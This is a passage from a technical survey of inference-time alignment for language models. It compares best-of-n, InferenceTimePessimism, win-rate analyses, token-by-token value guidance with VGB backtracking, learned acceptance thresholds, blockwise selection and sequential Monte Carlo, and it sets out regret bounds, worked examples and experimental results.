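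w ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, no ratio exceeds 21. For the exponentially tilted distribution at the same β, the earlier limit of exp(R_max/β) is 485 million, although the actual ratio can be far smaller. (Huang and colleagues write this exponential as a lower bound on the ratio, but it is an upper bound.)

The same β steers with different strength under the two penalties, so a fairer comparison holds the mean reward fixed. In the example with curt, full and checked answers, the tilted distribution has a mean reward of 1.036 and needs 35.7 draws per accepted response. The χ² target reaches the same mean with β = 0.127 and needs 15.8 draws. It returns the full answer 72% of the time and the checked answer 16% of the time, compared with 32% and 36% for the tilted distribution.

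Huang and colleagues prove that, with about R_max/β draws up to logarithmic factors, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most of order

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

A large β keeps the output too close to the base model, and a small β gives errors in the reward model too much influence. At β = ε/√C all three terms are equal, so the regret is of order √(C·ε²), which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor. The next table compares this regret with that of best-of-n for R_max = 1 and C = 10. Each entry is again the sum of the terms in the bound, without constants or logarithms.

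| ε | Best n for best-of-n | Regret bound | Draws for InferenceTimePessimism | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 159 | 0.189 | 316 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 0.041 | 3,162 | 0.0095 |
| 0.0001 | 3,420 | 0.0088 | 31,623 | 0.00095 |

The lower regret requires more draws, of order √C/ε instead of (C/ε)^(2/3). The earlier lower bound implies that the dependence on ε is unavoidable. That bound covers only problems where C is small, so it doesn't establish whether the factor √C is necessary.

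For a fixed β, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large n. Performance that starts out better than the bound can still decline, but not below the level the bound guarantees. In the example with flawed responses, InferenceTimePessimism with the recommended β of 0.001 returns a good response 98.9% of the time for large n. Best-of-n does so at most 95% of the time, and almost never when n is very large.

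In this example, β is also easier to choose for the χ² target than for the tilted distribution. The χ² target returns a good response at least 90% of the time for any β between about 0.00001 and 0.011, a thousandfold range, while the tilted distribution does so for β between about 0.004 and 0.145, a 35-fold range. When β is below about 0.004, the tilted distribution's exponential weighting turns the flawed responses' slightly higher scores into much higher probabilities.

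### Experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller batches from this pool. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

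The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model. Each cell lists InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second. The columns are four reward models of increasing size.

| Base model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
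| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single draw for every base model, while InferenceTimePessimism was slightly more accurate than a single draw. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 was more accurate than InferenceTimePessimism, by as much as 10.5 points on Mistral-7B, where the standard errors were below 2 points. The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage because the reported results use its best β but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

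On MATH, Mistral-7B with the smallest reward model lost 20% of its accuracy under best-of-n and gained 10% under InferenceTimePessimism. Most of the other differences on MATH and MMLU were within statistical uncertainty. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as their method. They attribute this to the pass-or-fail reward, for which C and C∞ are equal. A test with graded rewards would be more informative, but the only one they ran, on 128 chat questions with five repetitions, was too noisy to separate the methods.

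The distribution of scores helps explain why best-of-n can work well at large n. For one GSM8K problem, the response that the largest reward model scored highest was correct, so best-of-n would select a correct answer if n were large enough. The theory assumes only that the reward model's mean squared error is small, which allows much worse errors among top-scoring responses.

InferenceTimePessimism can also be too conservative. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared the methods for n up to 1,024 on the same three datasets and on a chat task where a second reward model supplied the true reward. As n increased, accuracy under best-of-n often rose and then fell. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the fall but stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable.

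The Best-of-Tails paper argues that the choice between linear and exponential weights should depend on how many responses score near the maximum. It models scores as lying between 0 and 1 and assumes that a score is within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). With κ = 10, 79% of responses score above 0.9, and the differences among their scores are small and may be errors, so the paper recommends linear weights. With κ = 0.1, only one response in ten billion scores that high, and exponential weights are better at picking out rare good responses. The Best-of-Tails method estimates κ for each prompt from the top √n scores and chooses a weighting between linear and exponential. In the paper's experiments, it reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism, and its true reward did not decline at large n. The estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

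The early plateau may partly reflect how Hsu and colleagues define InferenceTimePessimism. Their formula makes the weight proportional to the score and leaves out the threshold λ. If the average score is 0.5, these weights can at most double the probability of any response, however many draws the sampler makes. With the threshold, a smaller β can concentrate the output on the highest-scoring responses.

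### Win rate instead of expected reward

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. (Block also co-authored the paper by Huang and colleagues.) Sriraman and Block keep the sampling framework but measure performance by win rate against the base model, so regret is now the comparator's win rate minus the algorithm's.

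They also measure the reward model's error differently. The pairwise error ε_pw is the probability that r̂ and r* disagree about which of two responses from the base model is better, where a tie under only one of them counts as half a disagreement. For the comparator's distance from the base model, they use the capping error from approximate rejection sampling with threshold M:

L(M) = E_*[max(0, 1 − M/w)].

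Up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is then at most

n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + L(n/log(1/ε_pw)).

Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of the minimum of M·ε_pw + L(M) over M. Best-of-n with the right n therefore achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. Since L(M) is at most C/(4M), the best n for C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.0001 is about 158 and the bound is 0.032, again ignoring logarithms.

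The distance to the comparator can matter even less. If the reward model never gives two responses the same score, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) under r̂. Its likelihood ratio is at most n, so its win rate under r* is lower by at most n·ε_pw. No comparator can have a win rate above 1, so the regret is at most

1/(n + 1) + n·ε_pw.

With ε_pw = 0.0001 and n = 100, this is 0.02 for every comparator, whether it is 1 nat or 100 nats from the base model. A comparator may return far better responses, but each still counts as only one win. Distance matters again when responses can tie. On a test that the base model passes once in M attempts, a sampler that finds no pass ties with almost every opponent and has a win rate just below 50%. Sriraman and Block prove that, even with a perfect reward model, some problems require about M draws when the comparator's largest ratio is M.

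Best-of-n still declines at large n under this measure, because the first term of its regret bound grows with n. Sriraman and Block remove the decline with a small change: draw n responses, rank them by score, and return a random one from the top n/M, rounded up. For n up to M this is ordinary best-of-n. For larger n it approximates the base model conditioned on scoring in the top 1/M, and no likelihood ratio exceeds M. When scores don't tie, the KL divergence approaches log M and then stops growing. The regret is at most of order

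L(M) + M·ε_pw + 1/n,

in which no term grows with n. In the example with flawed responses, setting M = 200 gives a good response 97% of the time at n = 1,000 and 98% at n = 10,000 or 100,000. The user still has to choose M. A value of 10,000 would admit mostly flawed responses, and a value of 10 would admit mostly ordinary ones.

InferenceTimePessimism can have much higher regret in win rate than this variant. For any factor c, there is a problem on which the regret of InferenceTimePessimism's target is at least c times the variant's, even with the best β for InferenceTimePessimism and the best M for the variant. The difference in win rate may still be small, because the result is about the ratio of the two regrets.

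### Why the two analyses disagree

The theorems are compatible because they define a good response and a good reward model differently. In the worst cases for expected reward, a sampler loses a lot by missing a few rare responses with high true rewards. Under win rate, a response in the top 1% already beats nearly every opponent, so replacing it with a better one raises the win rate by less than one percentage point.

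A small error on one measure of reward error doesn't guarantee a small error on the other. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither ε_pw nor the response that best-of-n returns, but it can greatly increase the mean squared error. This is one reason Sriraman and Block prefer a measure based on rankings. They add that developers usually train reward models on comparisons between responses, so the numerical scale of the true reward may have no clear meaning.

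Conversely, a reward model can have a tiny mean squared error and still rank many pairs wrongly. Suppose half the responses have true rewards within ε/2 of one another, and the reward model adds or subtracts ε at random. The mean squared error is ε², but at least one pair in sixteen is in the wrong order no matter how small ε is. These mistakes hardly affect expected reward because the responses are almost equally good, but each one counts fully in the pairwise error.

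A small pairwise error does not guarantee a high expected reward either. Sriraman and Block construct problems in which ε_pw and L(M) are both close to zero while the regret in expected reward is arbitrarily large. This requires rewards with no upper limit. A medical assistant whose rare mistakes are catastrophic would be closer to this case than a chatbot that users compare with a rival, so the better measure depends on the application.

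For pass-or-fail rewards, both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. The win rate in this case is one half plus half the difference in pass rates, so maximising one maximises the other.

Both sets of bounds are of little use for inaccurate reward models. If a reward model misranks one pair in five, n·ε_pw reaches 1 at n = 5, so the win-rate bound is uninformative for n ≥ 5. With R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.32, √(C·ε²) is also about 1, the largest regret possible. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may make their bounds too conservative, and best-of-n often keeps improving at n well above the point where such bounds become uninformative.

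The win-rate results also depend on the opponent. Developers often compare a model with a stronger one rather than with its own base model. Sriraman and Block extend their theorems to this case, but the term for reward error grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio of the opponent's probabilities to the base model's, which can be extremely large for long responses.

Sometimes no reward function can represent people's preferences, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) handles this case by estimating which response wins in each pair from a batch of n. It then computes a minimax solution, a way of choosing among the responses at random that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent. The remaining disadvantage against that opponent is at most of order ε times a coverage coefficient, where ε is now the preference model's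 error.

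## Guiding generation token by token

Best-of-n and rejection sampling score a response only once it is complete, so one bad token can make them discard an otherwise good response. A sampler that can score unfinished text can correct each token as it is generated. If those scores are perfect, the number of draws needed can grow just linearly with response length, even when the KL divergence from the base model is large.

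### Drawing each token from the target

Let τ(y) be the weight of a complete response: exp(r(y)/β) for the exponentially tilted distribution, or 1 and 0 for a constraint. The value of an unfinished response is its expected final weight if the base model completes it:

V(y_≤h) = E_ref[τ(y) | y_≤h],

where y_≤h stands for the first h tokens. Before the first token, V equals Z. Adding up the target probabilities of every way to finish a prefix gives π*(y_≤h) = π_ref(y_≤h)·V(y_≤h)/Z. Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives

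π*(y_h | y_<h) = π_ref(y_h | y_<h)·V(y_≤h)/V(y_<h).

A sampler with access to V can therefore multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the value of the resulting prefix, rescale the products to sum to one, and draw a token. Over a whole response, the ratios of successive prefix values multiply to τ(y)/Z, which is w(y), so the output follows the target distribution exactly.

If there are too many possible tokens to score them all, the sampler can use rejection sampling at each position. The expected number of draws at a position is the largest value of V(y_≤h)/V(y_<h) over the possible next tokens, so the expected total for a response of H tokens is at most H times the largest such ratio at any position. Rejection sampling on whole responses instead takes C∞ draws of H tokens each, and C∞ can be a product of H of these ratios.

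The largest per-token ratio can exceed C∞, although Rohatgi and colleagues state that it never does. In the earlier example where 1% of responses satisfy a constraint after A and 50% do after B, C∞ is 17. If the second token alone decides the outcome, its ratio after A is 100. But such prefixes are rare under the target. If the sampler adapts its acceptance rule to the prefix, the expected number of draws at a position is E_ref[max V]/Z, where the maximum is over the next token. This is at most C∞ because no value exceeds the largest final weight.

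Suppose the base model generates strings of 50 letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and the target forbids c. Then Z = (2/3)^50 and the KL divergence is 50·log 1.5, or 20.3 nats. Rejecting whole strings takes about 640 million strings, or 32 billion letters. Abandoning each string at its first c reduces this to 1.9 billion letters, a factor of about 17. Keeping the letters before the c and redrawing only the c takes 1.5 draws per position, or 75 in total, a further reduction by a factor of about 25 million.

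A language model computes the probabilities of all next tokens in a single pass, so repeated draws at one position take little extra compute. Evaluating V usually adds the most compute.

A yes-or-no check on prefixes is enough in this example because all c-free prefixes of the same length have the same value. It is also enough when the user needs only one valid string. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares whole-string and token-by-token rejection for random strings of D bits when only the all-zero string is valid. On average, the first takes D·2^D token draws and the second takes 2D. In general, like token masking, such a check guarantees validity but does not reproduce the target's probabilities.

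### Why exact values are rarely available

V is an average over every possible completion, and estimating it by simulation takes many samples when success is rare. At the start of the forbidden-letter string, getting one success would take hundreds of millions of simulated completions. A formula gives the value directly in this example, but most tasks have no such formula.

Botta and colleagues show that the difficulty can be computational even when the base model is trivial. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total. Each bit of a string indicates whether one number is included, and a string is valid if the included numbers reach the total. Checking a finished string only requires adding up those numbers, but finding a valid string is NP-hard. With an exact value function, a sampler could easily find one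 by avoiding every prefix with value zero, so computing the values must be NP-hard too.

In another construction, the obstacle is lack of information. The model generates D − 1 random bits and then a final bit calculated from them. The constraint requires an even number of ones, but the final bit makes the number odd unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret prefix. Without a process verifier, an algorithm has to try prefixes until it finds the secret one. The theorem gives a minimum of 2^(D−1) queries, although searching in random order finds the prefix after about half that many on average.

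Rohatgi and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for graded rewards. In their construction, the base model generates uniformly random bits, a random set containing a fraction 10/C of all strings earns a reward of 1, and β is 1/log C. The target distribution then puts more than 90% of its probability on the rewarded strings. An algorithm that makes C/40 reward evaluations has at most a one-in-four chance of finding any of them, so it cannot reliably distinguish this problem from one with no rewarded strings. Sampling within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the target therefore takes a number of evaluations proportional to C. Stopping partway through a string does not help, because its first bits carry no information about its reward.

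### How small errors compound

In practice, samplers use an approximation V̂ of the value function V. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which V̂ is always within a modest factor of V but the output is badly wrong.

The first is the forbidden-letter task. Suppose V̂ is correct except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler still never writes c, but it chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. The expected number of a's is then too high by about εH/4, while its standard deviation is only about √H/2. The total variation distance from the target therefore grows like ε√H until it approaches 1. For ε = 0.1, a normal approximation gives these values:

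| Letters | Excess a's | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 119 | 35.4 | 0.91 |

The paper's general upper bound is H·√(2·log(1 + ε)), which grows faster than the error in this example. If V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε everywhere, each next-token probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)², and the KL divergence per token is at most 2·(log(1 + ε))². By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the total KL divergence. This gives a tighter bound of √H·log(1 + ε), so the distance grows no faster than √H.

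In the other example, the base model writes random bits, and each 1 multiplies a string's final weight by e, so under the target 73% of the bits are ones. V̂ is one step late, giving each prefix the correct value of the prefix one bit shorter. It is never off by more than a factor of 1.86, but it doesn't depend on the newest bit, so it can't guide the choice of that bit. The sampler therefore reproduces the base model, with 50% ones, and its KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per bit, or 6 nats for 50 bits.

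Errors do not compound if V̂ is consistent, meaning that the value of every prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions under the base model. V̂ is then the exact value function for a slightly different target, and the total variation distance is at most √(2·log(1 + ε)) for any length. One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and derive V̂ from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Sampling with V̂ is then equivalent to sampling from the second model. Value functions fitted directly to rewards are generally not consistent.

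### Backtracking with VGB

In the delayed example, V̂ does reveal whether a bit was a good choice, but only after the sampler has written the next one. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can use this information because it sometimes deletes tokens. It treats all prefixes as a tree and takes a random walk on it. From an unfinished prefix, the walk chooses between two kinds of move:

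- add a token, with weight equal to its base probability times V̂ of the longer prefix;
- delete the latest token, with weight equal to V̂ of the current prefix.

It can only add a token to the empty prefix and only delete one from a complete response. The version with a proven guarantee also leaves the text unchanged half the time.

The link between each prefix y_≤h and the prefix one token shorter has weight π_ref(y_≤h)·V̂(y_≤h). The walk chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to these weights, so in the long run it visits each position in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A complete response has only one link. If the sampler uses the exact final weight for it, that link has weight π_ref(y)·τ(y), which is proportional to π*(y). Errors in V̂ at earlier positions therefore affect how long the walk takes, but not the relative frequencies of complete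 responses. Sinclair and Jerrum introduced the original version of this walk in 1989 to turn approximate counting into nearly exact sampling.

Backtracking takes extra steps. With exact values, adding a token and deleting one are equally likely at every unfinished prefix, so the walk takes H² moves on average to first complete a response of H tokens. For 50 tokens that is 2,500 moves, compared with 50 for a sampler that never goes back.

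If V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V everywhere and the final weights are exact, a run of about

H²·(1 + ε)^4·log(1/δ)

steps is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for its complete responses to be within total variation distance δ of the target. A run ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so a user may need on the order of H runs, or H³ steps. A variant that stays longer at complete responses reduces this to about H². Without backtracking, more computation cannot remove the error of order ε√H. With it, a tenfold smaller δ adds only a fixed number of steps.

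The guarantee is much weaker if V̂ is accurate only on average over the target's prefixes and the final weights are inexact. The number of steps then grows like H^5/δ^4. Except on a fraction δ of the target's probability mass, the output probability is too low by a factor of at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. This factor is about 29,000 for H = 50 and ε = δ = 0.1, so the theorem mainly shows that the number of steps need not grow exponentially.

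The researchers tested VGB with trained value functions, stopping each run at the first complete response, which is faster but can bias the output. One task was to complete a sequence of nested brackets. The base model was a small transformer trained mostly on square brackets, and the prompt contained only round ones. Each method generated 3,000 completions of 17 tokens without access to the true reward, and the table shows the results.

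| Method | Steps per completion | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token by token, no backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to change direction. The H² calculation predicts 289 steps for VGB with exact values, fairly close to the measured 393.

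A user who can check finished completions would get a correct one in fewer steps by restarting the sampler without backtracking, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB's advantage is that its output is closer to the target. The researchers compared where opening brackets appeared on twelve difficult prompts, using exact final rewards. The average error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 without backtracking, and VGB had the lower error on every prompt. VGB took 416 steps on average, while rejecting whole completions took 604 but gave exact samples. The version with momentum had about the same error as sampling without backtracking.

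In a task with parity checks, V̂ was slow to learn which bit to choose but quickly learned to detect a mistake one bit later, as in the delayed example. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found valid strings faster than the sampler without backtracking, and its advantage grew with string length.

VGB can also help without a trained value function. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Their V̂ was zero after any "e" and otherwise fell by a constant factor for each token left to generate. Masking tokens that contain an "e" led to text such as "two hamburgars". Over a broad range of constants, VGB's sentences had a higher probability under a larger model than those produced by masking, and GPT-4o-mini more often judged them coherent.

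### Learned acceptance thresholds

Madhow and colleagues call their learned caps Learnable Chernoff Baselines and use them as acceptance thresholds for token-by-token rejection. They developed the caps mainly for diffusion models, which turn noise or masked text into a finished output over T steps, but the theory also covers models that generate text from left to right.

Let v̂ be the logarithm of V̂. The sampler proposes a next state from the base model and accepts it with probability min(1, exp(v̂ − B)), where the threshold B depends on the current state. The method sets B to a learned prediction b plus an offset:

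B = b + (1/λ)·(log(1/δ) + log E[exp(λ(v̂ − b))]).

By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of large deviations, v̂ then exceeds B with probability at most δ. Training sets b and the number λ to minimise a bound on the sampling error.

The number of proposals needed depends on how much v̂ varies from one proposal to the next. Suppose its variation at each step is no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, and at most half the proposals from any state exceed the threshold. With perfect training and δ = 0.01, the theorems bound the total variation error per step at 0.27 and the expected number of proposals at 13.5. Reducing δ to 0.0001 lowers the error bound 60-fold, to 0.0045, but raises the bound on proposals only to 22. The error is measured relative to the distribution that v̂ defines, so it doesn't include errors in v̂ itself.

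Madhow and colleagues measure compute as a multiple of one ordinary generation, counting only calls to the base model. In their test on a mixture of Gaussians, where one base-model sample in a thousand earned a reward, the method used as many calls per sample as 5.5 ordinary generations. Best-of-n needed about seven times as many calls for comparable rewards.

The savings were smaller on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. The task was to write three sentences beginning with the letters A, B and C, and the score is the share of these requirements that the text met.

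| Method | Score | Cost in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Exact rejection at each step, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so learned thresholds roughly matched best-of-2 with 20% to 40% fewer calls. They needed one eighth as many calls as exact rejection at β = 0.1.

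### Choosing among blocks

Blockwise best-of-n avoids acceptance thresholds. It generates n candidate blocks of B tokens (B is now a length, not a threshold), keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the base model is at most

E[⌈H/B⌉]·(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where ⌈H/B⌉ is the number of blocks and the average is over the lengths of the responses it produces. Each block adds at most the divergence of ordinary best-of-n, whatever scores the method uses.

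For a 200-token response with blocks of 20 tokens and n = 4, the limit is 6.4 nats and the method generates 800 tokens. Ordinary best-of-4 also generates 800 tokens, but its limit is 0.64 nats. Reaching 6.4 nats with ordinary best-of-n would take about 1,570 responses, or 314,000 tokens. A larger divergence does not guarantee a higher reward. Citing earlier experiments on controlled decoding, Beirami and colleagues report that in practice the method achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with n about ten times smaller.

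The forbidden-letter task suits this method well. With five-letter blocks and 32 candidates per block, at least one candidate has no c 98.9% of the time. The method therefore produces a valid 50-letter string 90% of the time while generating 1,600 letters.

Always keeping the highest-scoring block can fail even when the scores are exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random strings of H bits. For H = 50, strings that start with 1 earn a reward of 2^(−24). Strings that start with 0 earn a reward of 1 if their last 25 bits are all zero, and 0 otherwise. Starting with 1 therefore has twice the value of starting with 0. Beam search keeps several of the highest-valued prefixes at each step, so it drops every string that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 16 million prefixes. Sampling in proportion to reward instead chooses 0 first one time in three, and then always earns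 a reward of 1. Selecting the maximum also reduces variety, which explains why choosing the best of eight candidates at each token gave only 18 distinct correct completions in the bracket task.

### The cost of training the value function

The usual way to train V̂ is to draw complete responses from the base model, cut them at various points and fit V̂ to the final weights by regression. This works only if some of the training responses succeed. In the forbidden-letter task with 50 letters, 10,000 training strings would almost certainly all contain a c, so the fitted values would be zero everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues trained on this task with strings of 5 to 10 letters, which avoid c 13% of the time at 5 letters and 1.7% at 10.

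Even when some training responses succeed, V̂ may be accurate only on prefixes that the base model often writes. Suppose the base model writes strings of 50 random bits. A string has positive weight only if its first 25 bits are all zero, and one secret choice of the other 25 bits receives half the target's probability. A V̂ with no information about the secret is wrong only after 25 zeros, which the base model writes once in 34 million strings. Its average relative error under the base model is about 0.00000003, but no algorithm can use it to find the secret string.

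Madhow and colleagues prove a guarantee based on errors under the base model. For rewards between −B₀ and B₀, it bounds the total variation distance by ½·exp(2B₀/β) times the square root of the summed mean squared errors of v̂. With B₀ = 1 and β = 0.1, this multiplier is about 240 million, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

In the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained value functions on 10,000 completions for a single prompt, or 170,000 tokens. At a 2.8% success rate, about 280 of these completions were already exact samples from the target. Over the twelve prompts, VGB took an average of 188 fewer steps per response than rejecting whole completions. It would therefore have to generate about 900 responses to a prompt before the steps saved equaled the number of training tokens, without counting the regression or the evaluations of V̂.

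If a value function works for many prompts, the computation used to train it is spread across them. To generate test cases for Python functions, Rohatgi and colleagues trained one on 50,000 responses of up to 32 tokens each, or at most 1.6 million tokens in total. With this value function, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for sampling without backtracking, but VGB made no clear difference to the types of objects or the number of distinct test cases. Madhow and colleagues trained an 82-million-parameter value model for LLaDA on 410 prompts that asked for polite refusals. On 102 new prompts, their method gave higher rewards than best-of-n with the same number of calls to the base model. The thresholds required almost no extra training because they reused the value model's prediction for the current state as b. Learning b separately from m samples per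 step requires computation of order m·T², or m·T if there are finitely many candidate functions.

Training does not always require exponentially many samples. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a result by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi for the case where β·log V is a linear function of known features of the prefix. In that case, an algorithm can learn a good value function in time that depends on the largest per-token ratio rather than C∞. It does this by exploring informative prefixes instead of relying on the base model to generate them by chance.

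## Resampling partial responses with sequential Monte Carlo

A sampler that guides a single response token by token cannot undo a bad choice unless it deletes text, as VGB does. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead extends N partial responses, called particles, in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and continues from copies of the others. Engineers used SMC to locate robots from noisy sensor readings long before anyone applied it to language models.

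### One round with ten particles

Each round has three steps:

1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(y_≤h)/V̂(y_<h), the factor by which the new token changed its estimated value.
3. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight.

In the last round, the exact final weight τ(y) replaces V̂(y), and the sampler returns one response drawn in proportion to the weights.

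In the earlier example, 90% of responses start with A and 10% with B. Responses satisfy the constraint 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B, so the value of the empty response is Z = 0.059. With exact values, a particle that starts with A gets weight 0.01/0.059 = 0.17, and one that starts with B gets 0.5/0.059 = 8.5. A typical batch of ten has nine A's and one B. The B holds 85% of the total weight, so eight or nine of the ten particles are copies of it after resampling. Under the target distribution, 85% of responses also start with B.

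With ten particles, 35% of batches contain no particle that starts with B. Resampling cannot create one, and nine out of ten of these runs end without a valid response. Averaged over all batches, only 57% of particles start with B after the first round, compared with about 84% when there are 100 particles.

Errors in V̂ affect which prefixes SMC copies, but not how it weights complete responses. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) show why in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*. Without resampling, a particle's overall weight is the product of its weights in each round. The intermediate V̂ terms each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave τ(y), up to a constant. SMC without resampling is therefore the same as soft best-of-n.

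Resampling makes the final responses less varied, because copies share their history. Many implementations therefore resample only when the weights are very uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all weights are the same. For nine A's and one B it is 1.4, so the batch is equivalent to little more than one particle.

### When partial responses carry no signal

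Suppose V̂ gives every unfinished response of the same length the same value, either because success depends only on the ending or because V̂ is uninformative. All weights are then equal until the last round, so resampling copies and drops particles at random. Each final particle, taken on its own, is still a draw from the base model. The chance that at least one of them satisfies a constraint is therefore at most N·Z, and a 50% chance of success requires at least 1/(2Z) = e^KL/2 particles. The number of particles needed thus grows exponentially with the KL divergence, as it does with independent draws.

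Random resampling can even make the search worse. Each round discards about 37% of the particles, and with 32 particles, all 32 descend from a single particle about 60 tokens back, on average. At the end of a 200-token response, they would share roughly their first 140 tokens. If success depended on an early choice, SMC would have tested only one option. A threshold on the effective sample size prevents this, because equal weights never trigger resampling.

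SMC helps when progress can be measured before a response is finished. Xefteri and colleagues asked models to write sentences with a given grammatical structure. They scored unfinished sentences with a tagger that links parts of the syntax tree to individual words, so a misplaced word could lower the score immediately. With a suitable way of proposing words, their method raised GPT2-large's F1 score, which measures agreement with the requested structure, from 12.3 to 93.7.

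### Twisted SMC and learned values

Early work on SMC for language models, by Lew and colleagues in 2023, scored partial responses with fixed information from the current token or a few tokens ahead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learned the scores instead, for targets that depend only on the complete response. They call a score a twist function, a term from older work in statistics. The best twist function is the value function V, up to a constant for each length. (Learned scores for prefixes were not new in themselves. FUDGE, a method from 2021, used them to guide one response at a time.)

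Let π*_h be the target's distribution over the first h tokens, and let π̂_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref·V̂ over the same prefixes. Contrastive twist learning trains V̂ to reduce the sum of KL(π*_h‖π̂_h) over all lengths h. Each update raises V̂ on prefixes of responses from the target and lowers it on prefixes from π̂_h. This direction of KL heavily penalizes a V̂ that is close to zero on prefixes that are likely under the target, because such a V̂ would make SMC drop those prefixes too early.

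The method needs samples from the target, which are hard to get. When rejection sampling is too slow, Zhao and colleagues run their sampler with the current V̂ and correct its output using the exact final weights. Exact samples are easy to get for some tasks, such as generating text that leads up to a given continuation. To train a model for this task, they generate a complete text from the base model and cut it in two. The first part is then an exact sample from the target for which the second part is the given continuation.

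A good V̂ can also improve the first step of each round. Instead of drawing the next token from the base model, the sampler can multiply the base probabilities by V̂, as in token-by-token guidance. The particle's weight then becomes

E_ref[V̂(y_≤h) | y_<h] / V̂(y_<h),

which does not depend on the token drawn. If V̂ is consistent from one token to the next, all these weights are 1 and there is nothing for resampling to correct.

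Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. When SMC drew tokens from the base model, it came close to exact samples only with many particles. With guided tokens, it needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference.

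They could check this because SMC also estimates Z. The product of each round's average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z if V̂ is scaled to 1 for the empty response. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this estimate is on average at most log Z, which gives a lower bound. A second calculation gives an upper bound but requires one exact sample from the target. The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the target. For a hard constraint, −log Z is the target's KL divergence from the base model, so the bounds also give a range for that divergence.

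The quality of the guidance varied greatly between tasks. For a single guided response, the KL divergence from the target to the output was 0.47 nats for one-star product reviews, 1.07 for toxic stories under a softer target, and 8.87 for filling in 15 tokens before a given continuation. By the e^KL rule, correcting the remaining error would take about 2, 3 and 7,000 guided draws, respectively.

### A guarantee on the number of particles

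With N particles and tokens drawn from the base model, Golowich and colleagues prove that

total variation distance ≤ √(H²·C_act·(C_χ² + 1)/N).

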